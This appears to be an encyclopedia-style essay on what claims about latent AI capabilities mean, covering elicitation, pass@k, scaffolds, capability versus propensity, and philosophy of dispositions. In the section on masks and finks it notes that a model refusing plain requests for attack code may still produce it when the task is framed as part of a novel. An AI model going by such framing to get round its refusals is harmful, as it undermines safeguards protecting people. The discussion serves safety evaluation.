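# Latent AI capabilities: causal powers or summaries of performance, and how elicitation should be reported

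## What a capability claim says and how it is tested

In artificial intelligence, a capability is something a system can do, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. Developers, safety researchers and regulators often make claims about capabilities. They might say, for example, that a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) can write working software or help a novice break into a computer network. Some of these claims concern latent capabilities, which a system has not yet shown under any conditions tried. Elicitation means changing those conditions after training to find out what a model can do.

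Researchers and philosophers disagree about what a capability claim means. Some hold that a capability is a causal disposition of the system, much as fragility is a disposition of a glass. Others treat the claim as shorthand for scores under a stated test procedure, and a third group thinks it describes what the model would do if it tried. Nearly all the evidence consists of scores, though, and scores change considerably when testers alter something other than the model.

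### One model, four scores

Suppose a team has 400 tasks, each with an automatic check for a correct answer. It uses 300 for development and holds out 100 for the final score. With a default prompt, a model solves 12 of the held-out tasks. The team then tries other wordings on the development tasks, and with the best one the model solves 31 of the held-out tasks. With the same prompt and ten attempts at each task, where one success is enough, it solves 47. Finally, the team trains the model further on a few hundred worked examples from the development set, and it then solves 70 with one attempt at each task. A claim about the model's capability could refer to any of these four scores.

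The suite is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, point out that every benchmark leaves a gap between the capability it measures and the one people care about in practice, and that most capabilities have no benchmark. So even if nobody disputed the score of 31, we still wouldn't know how well the 100 tasks represent any wider capability.

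A prompt is the text that the model receives. Harding and Sharadin treat a prompting strategy as a function from questions to inputs, since one question (the sum of 23 and 34, say) can be worded in many ways. The network assigns a score to every token, or word fragment, in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called sampling, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The temperature setting controls how often the draw departs from the top-scoring token. Because the draw is random, the same model with the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools and memory. Prompts, sampling and scaffolds don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, but fine-tuning, the further training behind the score of 70, does.

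The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: using prompts that encourage planning, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, generating many answers and choosing the best, adding scaffolds, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. The paper says elicitation experiments are designed to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking an ability means finding what was already there, whereas enhancing it means adding something. The score of 70 could be a case of either.

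### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The score of 47 is an instance of a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula holds for one task at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems on which the model's chance of success at one attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, these chances become almost 1, about 0.84 and about 0.05, which average 0.63. Averaging the three chances first (0.36) and then applying the formula would give 0.99. In the invented example, the same mistake would predict that a model that solves 31 tasks with one attempt solves about 98 with ten. It solves 47, which suggests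 that its chances vary widely between tasks and are close to zero on many of them.

In practice nobody knows p. Putting an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result, as Chen and colleagues show, so they draw a larger number of samples n for each task (200 in their case), count the correct ones, c, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer.

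The Codex results are old, but they follow much the same pattern as the invented ones. Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT fine-tuned on code, was tested on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem, while a GPT model of the same size without the training on code solved none. Further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised the figure to 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, this second model produced at least one correct solution for 77.5% of the problems.

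That last figure assumes a way to recognise the right answer, in this case the tests that define success. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. A user without such tests gets something closer to the lower figure. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied attempts help when only one has to be right.

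Another difficulty with reading pass@k as capability is that, for any p above zero, the formula approaches 1 as k grows. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any text, so with enough attempts it would "solve" every task in the suite. They conclude that a capability requires reasonably reliable success, and add that the threshold varies with the stakes. For hate speech, one occurrence may be enough to worry about.

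### Performance and competence

All four scores record performance, meaning what a system did on given tasks under given conditions. Linguists standardly contrast performance with competence. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined performance as the use of language in concrete situations and competence as the speaker's knowledge of the language. Natural speech reflects that knowledge imperfectly because it is full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky took competence to be a reality underlying behaviour. He held that habits and dispositions to respond might be evidence for it but could not be the subject matter of linguistics.

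Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines, drawing on developmental psychology. Babies drop their toys, which could equally reflect ignorance of gravity or poor motor control. When experimenters showed infants puppet shows in which objects floated without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They had some knowledge of gravity that their handling of toys did not show. Removing a constraint can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax.

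In the invented example, the rise from 12 to 31 may resemble the case of the infants, if the default prompt led the model to give correct answers in a format that the checker rejected. Or the tuned prompt may contain a method for solving the tasks, in which case the team supplied part of the competence. The distinction describes both possibilities, but neither it nor the scores alone are enough to tell which is correct.

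Harding and Sharadin require any account of capabilities to allow that a capability can stay the same while the methods for eliciting it change. This is a natural way to talk about prompts, but it presumes that something constant underlies the scores of 12, 31 and 47. Someone who reads capability claims as summaries of scores would deny that.

### Capability and propensity

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the inclination, or propensity, to do it. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a capability by how success changes with the task's demands, and a propensity by how behaviour changes with the incentives in the situation.

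Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the difference between capabilities and propensities mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In the usual model of test scores, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). More capability never lowers the probability of success in this model. For a propensity, they use a product of two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), with some rescaling. Here θ is the system's propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In their example, a system must choose the pot with more money but prefers red. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds 200, only a much stronger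 preference does. A system that fails in either case may still be able to compare two numbers.

Being able to ask a clarifying question is different from being able to recognise when one is needed. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask such questions when a request is vague. Qwen3.5-27B did so for 1.6% of requests whose purpose was unclear, and for 38.4% when a prompt encouraged questions. The paper concluded that the ability "resides in the pretrained weights" and was suppressed rather than absent. That conclusion seems premature, because in the paper's own control the same prompt raised the rate from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete requests, where no question was needed. After further training, the model did distinguish between the two kinds of request, asking questions on 88.4% of the unclear ones and 5.2% of the complete ones. The model could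 evidently produce clarifying questions before that training, but the prompting result doesn't support the claim that it could already recognise when they were needed.

### Whose capability it is

The answer to the question about the four scores depends on what "its" refers to in "its capability". Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights. The tokenizer, sampling procedure, prompts and filters then count as background conditions, like the lighting when someone has to tell real vases from forgeries. On this convention, the scores of 12, 31 and 47 belong to one model under three sets of conditions. The score of 70 belongs, strictly speaking, to a different model, because fine-tuning changed the weights. Crediting the original model with that score requires the further premise that the training brought out what the model could already do.

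They justify the convention by a more general rule that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model counts as part of the model. They regard the choice as largely a matter of usefulness, and accept that an elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model. But the rule can lead two groups to use the same name for different models. A company may offer its model to outsiders only behind a content filter and a built-in prompt, while its own staff test the model without them. The filter and prompt would then count as part of the model for the outsiders but not for the staff.

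Voudouris and colleagues advise evaluators to define first what they are measuring: the base model, the model as deployed with its prompts and filters, the model in interaction with users, or the whole product. They do not look for a general rule. A fragile glass remains fragile inside a protective box, though the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, the model and the filtered product are both worth measuring. If a filtered product never gives harmful instructions, a customer learns a good deal about the product, but much less about what would happen if somebody ran the weights without the filter.

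The choice of scaffold makes a large difference to the scores of agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, under a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% under Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, found that the ranking of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark, so there is no single best scaffold that everyone could agree to use. Agents' scores also vary when the same setup is run again. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) therefore argues that the effect of a new scaffold should be compared with the effect of rerunning the old one. It still finds real effects, but only for particular pairings of model and scaffold.

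Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this means for rankings, with data from 22 agent benchmarks. They define reliability as

signal variance / (signal variance + error variance),

where the signal is whatever differences the ranking is meant to capture. Suppose one model works unusually well with one scaffold. For a buyer who wants to rank complete systems, that is signal. For a researcher who wants to rank the models themselves, it is error. Depending on the benchmark, reliability came to between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. More tasks would hardly help, because this sort of error shrinks only as the number of scaffolds grows: even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Their "model", incidentally, includes a setting for how much reasoning it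 does, so the same weights at high and at minimal effort count as two models. That is a reasonable choice, and a different one from Harding and Sharadin's.

### Three causal claims

Suppose the claim is that the original weights have the capability to solve tasks of this kind. Someone who reads this claim causally may mean any of three things.

The weakest capability claim is a production claim, which says that something in the model, together with the circumstances, produces the successes. Voudouris and colleagues take this as a minimum for any disposition. A glass breaks because of its material and the force of the blow, and a model likewise answers correctly because of its weights and architecture and the problem put to it. They add that we can have evidence for such a link without knowing the mechanism. The claim can still be false. UNIFORM may give a right answer even though nothing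 in it responds to the question, and a calculator in the scaffold may do all the arithmetic. With ten attempts per task, the model produces the correct answer but the checker picks it out, so the production claim covers only part of what a user would need.

A stronger reading adds that the model's success on many tasks has a common cause in one property of the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define a capability roughly this way, as a latent property that explains and predicts success across tasks. The production claim does not imply a common cause. The model's 31 successes might come from a single planning skill or from 31 unrelated tricks in the same network, and the total would be the same. Fitting a statistical model to the scores of many systems does not by itself show which is the case. Voudouris and colleagues object that two tasks can receive the same difficulty value while requiring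 entirely different skills, since the fitted values summarise which systems passed which tasks but not why.

On the strongest reading, the capability is itself a cause, in addition to the weights. Everyday explanations imply this when they say that a model found a proof because it is good at mathematics. But the weights, the input and the sampling procedure already fix the probability of every output, so it is hard to see what the capability could add. A defender can reply that the weights are too detailed a description, since many different sets of weights would have found the proof, and what they share is being good at mathematics. The capability may well be a better explanation for that reason, but this makes it an additional cause only if being the best explanation is enough to make something a cause. Further testing of the invented model would not settle this, because a model with the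 same weights and no such extra cause would also be expected to score 12, 31 and 47.

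## The view that capabilities are causal dispositions

Realists about capabilities think that a model has a capability much as a glass has fragility. On their view, the model has it before anyone tests for it, something in the model is responsible for it, and test scores are evidence of it. If realists are right, a capability can go undetected through any number of tests, just as a glass can sit on a shelf for years and be fragile the whole time. The view doesn't require the capability to be a cause in addition to the weights, although some realists think that dispositions are causes.

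### Fragility and its basis

Philosophers who disagree about dispositions mostly share a vocabulary, which McKitrick sets out in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999). Fragility is a disposition, and shattering is its manifestation. A fragile glass shatters in certain circumstances, which include a trigger (the blow) and background conditions such as the temperature. The causal basis is the property of the glass that brings about the shattering. McKitrick takes this to be the way the silicon is bonded. Enough strain breaks some of the bonds, which starts a chain reaction that breaks others. The same disposition can have different bases in different things, as fragility does in glass and eggshells, which differ in structure. A single basis can also underlie more than one disposition. For example, the same feature of a metal makes it conduct both heat and electricity.

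Philosophers disagree about whether every disposition needs a basis. Hoffman, in *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?*, holds that, necessarily, any physical object with a disposition has it because of some intrinsic characteristic. David Armstrong also thought that dispositions need a basis, and concluded that calling a glass fragile is just a convenient way of talking about its microstructure and the laws of nature. Rom Harré and Edward Madden, in *Causal Powers* (1975), took powers to be basic instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits them, among others, with an argument from physics. Particles such as electrons seem to have no parts, so no arrangement of parts could be the basis of an electron's charge.

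Nancy Cartwright is another realist. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), she held that aspirin keeps its capacity to relieve headaches across situations, even when something stops it from working. Electric charge, one of her standard examples, has no single manifestation, because the force on a charged particle varies with the size and distance of the other charge. Cartwright thinks scientific laws express which capacities exist and how they work together.

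The dispute about bases matters less for language models than for electrons, because nobody doubts that a network's weights and architecture help produce its answers. Armstrong and Harré could agree that a model's capabilities have a basis, and disagree only about whether "capability" names that basis or something else.

### Demands, incentives and a response curve

Voudouris and colleagues have worked out what realism would mean for testing AI systems. They require dispositions to have a causal basis, come in degrees and allow comparison. One glass may be more fragile than another even if nobody has ever struck the two in the same way, and one model may be better at mathematics than another even if they have never taken the same test.

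They express a disposition as a probability,

p(v | π, θ),

where the vertical bar means "given". Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right answer. The symbol π stands for the properties of the situation that affect whether the behaviour occurs, such as the force of a blow or the length of a sum. θ stands for the properties of the system that interact with π, which testers have to infer. To measure the disposition, they keep the system fixed, change π, and record how often v occurs. The result is a curve, or a surface if π has several components.

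Some components of π are task demands, which make a behaviour harder, and others are incentives, which make it more or less attractive. For generating a cyberattack, the demands might include how many exploits the attacker has to chain together and how novel the vulnerability is. The incentives might include whether the prompt presents the attack as justified and whether there are signs of monitoring. The same formula covers capabilities, which concern the demands, and propensities, which concern the incentives. Voudouris and colleagues don't think these are the only two kinds of component, because the time for deliberation, the available tools and the ambiguity of the prompt may also matter.

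In their four-step procedure, testers name the system, hypothesise which properties of the task make it difficult, measure those properties independently of the system's scores, and then vary them to see how success changes. Arithmetic is one of their examples, but they give no figures for it, so the figures that follow are invented.

A team defines the system it is testing as one set of weights with a fixed prompt, a fixed temperature and no calculator. It supposes that additions get harder as the numbers get longer. Anyone can count the digits before the model answers anything. This matters because if the team called a sum hard whenever models failed at it, explaining a failure by the sum's difficulty would be circular. Voudouris and colleagues make the same complaint about statistical models that infer difficulty from scores. The team then gives the model 200 additions at each length.

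| Digits in each number | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 99 | 98 | 95 | 88 | 73 | 50 | 27 | 12 |

With d for the number of digits, the curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5(12 − d)))

fits these results closely. The 12 in the formula plays the part of θ, and its unit is digits: it is the length at which the model gets half the sums right. Someone who needs 90% accuracy can solve for d and get 7.6, and so could rely on the model for sums of up to seven digits.

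This model would score 95% on a benchmark with equal numbers of sums from the four shorter lengths, and about 40% on one drawn from the four longer lengths. Voudouris and colleagues compare such scores to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight indicators, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five of the eight react, so the tester reports a temperature of 62.5%. That figure would tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators the tester used.

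The hypothesis about digits could also be wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that carrying may matter too, and long sums usually involve more of it than short ones. The team could test this with 14-digit sums in which no column adds up to more than nine. If the model solved 95% of them, then length was not what made the earlier sums hard, and the threshold of 12 digits would hold only for sums with the usual amount of carrying. An advantage of this method is that a wrong theory of difficulty leads to a prediction that fails, whereas a benchmark average gives no prediction about carrying.

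Prompts are harder to handle. Suppose asking the model to write out each column moves the halfway point from 12 digits to 30. Voudouris and colleagues can treat the prompt as one more component of π, so that the curve becomes a surface. This seems right, but then no single number is the model's capability for addition, and anyone who quotes one has to say which prompt it belongs to. Realists can accept this, since charge doesn't produce a single force either. But specifying the prompt makes their reports look more like those of people who think a capability claim merely summarises scores under a stated procedure.

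The method could be most useful where testing is dangerous. Engineers can estimate a material's strength without breaking it, and Voudouris and colleagues hope to estimate dangerous capabilities in a similar way, by varying the demands of harmless tasks that share their structure with harmful ones. They admit that finding demands common to both is the main scientific difficulty. For addition, the curve predicts about 2% accuracy at 20 digits, which the team can check in a few minutes. Nobody should check the corresponding prediction for a biological weapon, so confidence in it would have to come from the theory of what makes such tasks hard, which is not yet mature.

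### Molière's objection

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate in a mock medical examination says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to make the senses drowsy. Saying that a model adds well because it has a capability for addition sounds similarly empty. This objection is serious for realists because little of their view would remain if powers explained nothing. Vetter (2020) argues in *Explanatory dispositionalism* that philosophers who appeal to powers are united by a claim about what explains what, rather than a claim about which properties exist.

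Taylor shows in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* that the joke contains several complaints. If the virtue is just the fact that opium regularly puts people to sleep, the explanation is circular. John Locke made this complaint about explanations that appeal to faculties in general, which he thought amounted to saying that something able to digest does the digesting. If the virtue is something more than the regularity, it is mysterious, because the regularity is the only evidence for it. In either case, the answer omits the mechanism a doctor would want to know, which is that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine that bind to receptors in the brain.

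Taylor thinks an explanation must report that one thing depends on another, in a way that matters to the people asking. The candidate's answer meets the first condition only if opium's effects depend on a power, and no theory of explanation can settle whether they do. But such explanations look better when they concern particular cases. Suppose Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue. This is worth knowing because it directs attention to the opium rather than the bedroom.

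Claims about capabilities can be informative in the same way. If two systems receive the same sum and only one gets it right, saying that one model can add and the other can't attributes the difference to the models, rather than to a lucky guess or a calculator in one of the scaffolds. A measured performance curve is much more informative because it predicts results on untested sums. Similarly, the claim that opium has a dormitive virtue would have been a better explanation if doctors had known how sleep varied with the dose.

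The objection still has some force. Voudouris and colleagues say that measured dispositions would have explanatory and predictive power even without knowledge of what happens inside the network. The claim about prediction is easy to accept. But if someone asks why this model's accuracy drops sharply at around 12 digits, replying that it has a 12-digit capability repeats the candidate's answer. A better explanation would need evidence about how the network adds.

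### Whether the basis does all the causing

Voudouris and colleagues attribute their three requirements to *Three Theses about Dispositions*, by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982). The attribution is a little surprising, because that paper argues that dispositions have a causal basis but also that they are distinct from that basis and are not causally active.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins the argument with someone knocking an object in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. If it is determined that the object won't break, it isn't fragile. If it is determined that it will, something about the object must be sufficient, together with the knock, to cause the breaking, and this is the causal basis. Different fragile things have different bases. If fragility were identical to both the basis in a glass and the basis in an eggshell, those two structures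 would be identical to each other, and they aren't. So fragility is distinct from both. But the basis and the knock are already sufficient to cause the breaking, so fragility has no causal role in it.

The same reasoning applies to models. Two networks with different weights may have the same curve for addition, so the capability is not identical to either set of weights, and it seems to cause nothing that the weights don't already cause.

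Armstrong would deny that the capability and its basis are distinct. He argued that fragility is, by definition, whatever property plays a certain causal role. The microstructure in fact plays that role, so fragility is the microstructure, and it causes breaking because the microstructure does. Stephen Mumford adapted this reply to allow for different bases by identifying only instances of the properties, so that the fragility of this glass is its bonding and the fragility of that eggshell is its structure. A model's capability for addition would then be whatever in its own weights does the adding. Elizabeth Prior objected that it is unclear what an instance of a property is if a single instance can belong to two different properties. A network might also contain two separate circuits, each enough to add correctly. Mumford would then have to count two capabilities for addition in one model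 or treat the two circuits together as a single basis. The second option seems more natural, but it makes "the basis" a looser notion than it was at the start of the argument.

Others reject the assumption that one sufficient cause rules out another. McKitrick denies that a complete explanation excludes competing ones. Jonathan Schaffer points out that when a large rock breaks a window, both halves of the rock are causes, even though either would have been enough. This example may not help with capabilities, because a capability is not a separate piece of a network in the way that each half is a separate piece of the rock.

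Frank Jackson, one of the three who first gave the argument, later developed a reply with Philip Pettit. It accepts that a disposition is not a further cause but holds that it can still explain. Suppose that water boils in a sealed flask, which cracks. A particular molecule, not the temperature, started the crack by striking the glass hard enough, but the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. Someone who knows only the path of the actual molecule doesn't know that the flask would have cracked anyway. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that supplies this further information a program explanation. In the same way, if we know that a model can add seven-digit numbers, we know that it would very probably have solved this sum with a different random draw, and that other networks with the capability would have solved it too. The capability then helps explain the success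 without being a further cause of it, which is a problem only for realists who want it to be one.

Testers can leave this debate unresolved. The production claim is that something in the model helps to produce its successes. This requires no more than that every disposition has a causal basis, which is a premise of the argument against causal powers.

### Masks and finks

C. B. Martin (1994) showed that a disposition cannot be defined by a simple conditional, such as "a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it". He imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device, an electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, so by the simple definition it is live even while it is dead. The device can also work in reverse and deaden a live wire just before contact. That wire is disposed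 to conduct but would not do so if touched. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish.

The glass in its protective box, by contrast, keeps the same structure throughout, so the box masks its fragility without removing it. David Lewis proposed a definition that deals with finks. Roughly, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the blow, would cause it to break if it were struck and kept that property for long enough. The live wire counts as disposed to conduct on this kind of definition, since it would have conducted if it had kept its free electrons. But the definition doesn't obviously help with the boxed glass, which keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

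An output filter that deletes attack code after the model has written it is a mask of the same kind. A company could also build something closer to a fink, such as software that detects dangerous requests and swaps the model's weights for a version without the relevant knowledge before the model can answer. The two would look alike from the outside. They would differ for a thief who stole the files only if those files included the original weights.

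A test can also indicate a disposition that the object lacks. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone nearby hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart when he hears the sound, so the dish mimics fragility. Similarly, a scaffold that silently passes every long sum to a calculator makes a model mimic the capability for addition.

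Filters are outside the model, but training a model to refuse changes its weights, and philosophers disagree about whether such an internal change can block a disposition without removing it. Sungho Choi holds that nothing inside an object can interfere with its dispositions in this way. In his view, an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass isn't fragile if it also has an inner property that would remove that structure as soon as anyone struck it. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, similarly argue that a system which blocks its own response doesn't have the disposition. On this reasoning, a model trained to refuse has no disposition to write attack code on request. Randolph Clarke and others have criticised Choi's view. For models, much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the request. The model may not be disposed to produce the code when a user asks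 plainly, but may still be disposed to produce it when the user presents the task as part of a novel. A safety tester who has seen only refusals of plain requests has evidence only about the first disposition.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose, in place of the simple conditional, that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which someone strikes it. A boxed glass counts as fragile because in most of those cases it isn't in a box. This fits the idea that dispositions come in degrees, but it requires a way to weigh infinitely many cases against each other. The same problem arises for prompts. A model may fail under nearly all possible wordings of a question and succeed under the few that people actually use, and the formula p(v | π, θ) doesn't determine which wordings should count.

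These cases also raise the question of what has the disposition. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024) say in *Capabilities* that a disposition can begin or end only if its bearer changes physically, as when salt stops being soluble because its lattice changes. If the bearer is the set of weights, a new prompt cannot give the model a capability. Fine-tuning could, because it changes the weights, but that change doesn't prove that a capability is new.

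Barack and Jaegle instead argue that intelligence, which they define as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, belongs to an agent together with its context. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket can jointly light a bulb, though no one or two of them can. This view fits a model whose scaffold includes a calculator well, but the argument for it is weaker when applied to agents in general. They reason that because performance changes with context, the disposition must extend beyond the agent. But salt dissolves in water and not in oil, and we still attribute solubility to the salt alone.

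Some dispositions, however, depend on a thing's surroundings. McKitrick's example is vulnerability, which a thing can lose when somebody builds a fortress around it. The capacity to do damage may be similar, because the same weights can do more damage with an internet connection. A realist can therefore say that the model itself has the ability to write attack code, but that the ability to attack a particular network belongs to the model together with its tools and access.

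### What a realist says of the four scores

A realist would say that the team has evidence of a capability but has not yet measured it. Each of the four invented scores (12 with the default prompt, 31 with a better one, 47 with ten attempts, 70 after fine-tuning) is a total over a mixture of tasks whose demands nobody has measured, so none of them is the model's capability.

A realist can attribute the first three scores to one stable basis in different circumstances. The team could find out how the better prompt helped by counting the steps each task requires and plotting success against steps under both prompts. If the default prompt led the model to give correct answers in a format the checker rejected, success should be low even on one-step tasks, and the better prompt should raise it however many steps a task requires. The default prompt would then have masked the capability. If the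 better prompt supplied a method, the two curves should start close together and separate as the number of steps grows. In that case the prompt made the tasks less demanding, and its writer deserves some of the credit for the 31.

The 47 needs no separate capability, since the chances of success at a single attempt are enough to account for it.

The 70 is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning may have built a new basis, or it may have removed something that kept an existing one from showing. Realists think one of these descriptions, or a mixture of both, is correct whether or not any score reveals it, and they would look inside the network for the answer.

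## The view that capability claims summarise performance under a protocol

On the descriptive view, a capability claim summarises how a system performed under a stated protocol, meaning the tasks, prompt, sampling settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. The inside of the network could not, on this view, settle what a model's capability is. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Many more researchers adopt the view without saying so. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that nearly all AI evaluations report a simple average, which amounts to treating a model's capability as its average performance on the benchmark's questions.

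On a strict version of the view, saying that the invented model has a capability of 31 means only that it solved 31 of the 100 held-out tasks with the tuned prompt and one attempt at each. A more modest version treats the score as grounds for predicting that the model will solve about 31% of similar tasks under similar conditions. If 100 new tasks are drawn at random from the same source, the model should usually solve between about 18 and 44 of them.

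### Bridgman on length

The strict version of this view applies an idea from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, at which every known gauge broke down. This gave him a practical reason to ask what a quantity means when nobody can measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he answered that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

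His main example was length. To find the length of a house, we lay a measuring rod along it repeatedly and count. We can't do that for the distance to a star, so astronomers use light. Bridgman concluded that length measured with a rod and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, which should have two names. He also held that a concept has no meaning in regions that experiment hasn't reached. Physicists will still talk about such regions, but they are then extrapolating by convention, and only later experiments can justify the extrapolation.

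Bridgman thought the habit of thinking about operations would have prepared physicists for Einstein's discovery. They had assumed that two events simply were simultaneous or weren't. Einstein asked how an observer would establish simultaneity, and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. A similar argument supports the strict version of the descriptive view. Always naming the prompt leaves room for a new prompt to more than double a model's score, which would surprise someone who believes the model simply has a certain level of mathematical ability.

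### Ryle on knowing French

The modest version owes more to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that when we say a sleeping man knows French, our statement is an "inference-ticket". It entitles us to expect, for example, that he will understand a French telegram, and to explain why he understood yesterday's. It doesn't report anything going on in him while he sleeps.

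Ryle's opponents think there must be something behind an inference ticket, just as there must be rails if trains run between two towns. Ryle replies that we often know that a wire conducts electricity without having found a hidden process in it. The only use of such a process would be to entitle us to make predictions we already make, and the only evidence for it is that those predictions succeed. He adds that if every inference needs rails, then the inference from successful predictions to the existence of rails needs rails too, and so on without end.

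This argument works well against a capability that someone posits only to account for scores. It works less well against the weights, because engineers can copy and change them, and nobody infers their existence from successful predictions. But Ryle didn't deny that bacteria cause diseases, only that the causal connection is a third thing in addition to the bacteria and the disease. A defender of the descriptive view can likewise agree that the weights help produce the answers, and deny only that the capability is a further item in the network.

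Ryle accepted that "knows French" is vague. We still say a man knows French if he fails to respond when he is drunk or in a panic, or if he mistranslates a highly technical treatise. Speakers roughly agree on which occasions count. They have no such agreement for language models, which is a good reason to state a protocol with a capability claim.

### What the view gains

Claims about performance under a protocol are easy to check. If a team reports 31 successes under a full protocol, anyone with the model can rerun the test to see whether the team was right. A realist who says that a model has a capability that something is masking may be correct, but it can be hard to say what result would show otherwise.

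The descriptive view also avoids assumptions about what happens inside the system. Hoscilowicz notes that several incompatible accounts of a model's inner workings can fit the same outputs, and therefore does not infer properties such as intent from those outputs. This caution matters most with tests designed for people. When a law graduate passes an examination, we expect them to have other skills too, because people who pass usually do. The same may not be true of language models, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, warn against simply giving models tests made for humans. The summary "passed this examination with this prompt" is accurate whether or not the model has those other skills.

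### Capabilities nobody has tested

The strict version has trouble with latent capabilities. It implies that the model neither had nor lacked the capability to score 31 before the invented team tried its better prompt, because nobody had yet carried out the operation that gives that score. Bridgman would have allowed the team to guess, as long as it called the guess an extrapolation. That is honest but not much help to a safety tester, who wants to know whether a model could assist an attacker before an attacker finds the right prompt, and whose question seems to have an answer already.

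On the modest version, a capability claim can cover performance that nobody has tested. In Ryle's account, a dry lump of sugar is soluble because it would dissolve in any water, at any time. Suppose the team had already searched for better prompts for nine similar models and had at least doubled the score each time. Before starting a search for the tenth model, it would have good reason to expect more than 24 successes. Testing the model could refute that prediction.

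Ryle lists several uses of the word "can". John Doe can swim because he has learned how and not forgotten, Richard Roe can swim in the sense that he is able to learn, and a woman can swim now that her doctor no longer forbids it. Similarly, someone who says that a model can write attack code may mean that it does so when asked, that it would after fine-tuning, or that it would without its filter. Evidence for one of these predictions may not be evidence for another.

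Ryle also held that to say something can happen is to deny that we are entitled to infer that it won't. This suits a cautious tester, for whom "the model may be able to do this" means that nobody should count on its failing. But it causes a problem if what we are entitled to infer depends on our evidence. Suppose two models have identical results on every test so far, and only one would succeed with a prompt that nobody has tried. Our evidence about them is the same, yet only one can do the task. To describe the difference, a defender of the view has to appeal to what each model would do, whether or not anyone has grounds to predict it.

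### Two protocols, one name

If each protocol defines its own capability, then five prompts, four scaffolds, three temperatures and three budgets make 180 capabilities for a single benchmark. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised this problem against Bridgman. He argued that endlessly many concepts of length and temperature would defeat one of the main aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe.

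Bridgman's partial answer was that scientists may keep one name for two procedures if both give the same numbers wherever both apply. He regarded this as a practical convenience, not as proof that the procedures measure the same thing. The default prompt and the tuned prompt both apply to the same 100 tasks but give scores of 12 and 31, so by Bridgman's standard they don't qualify for a common name.

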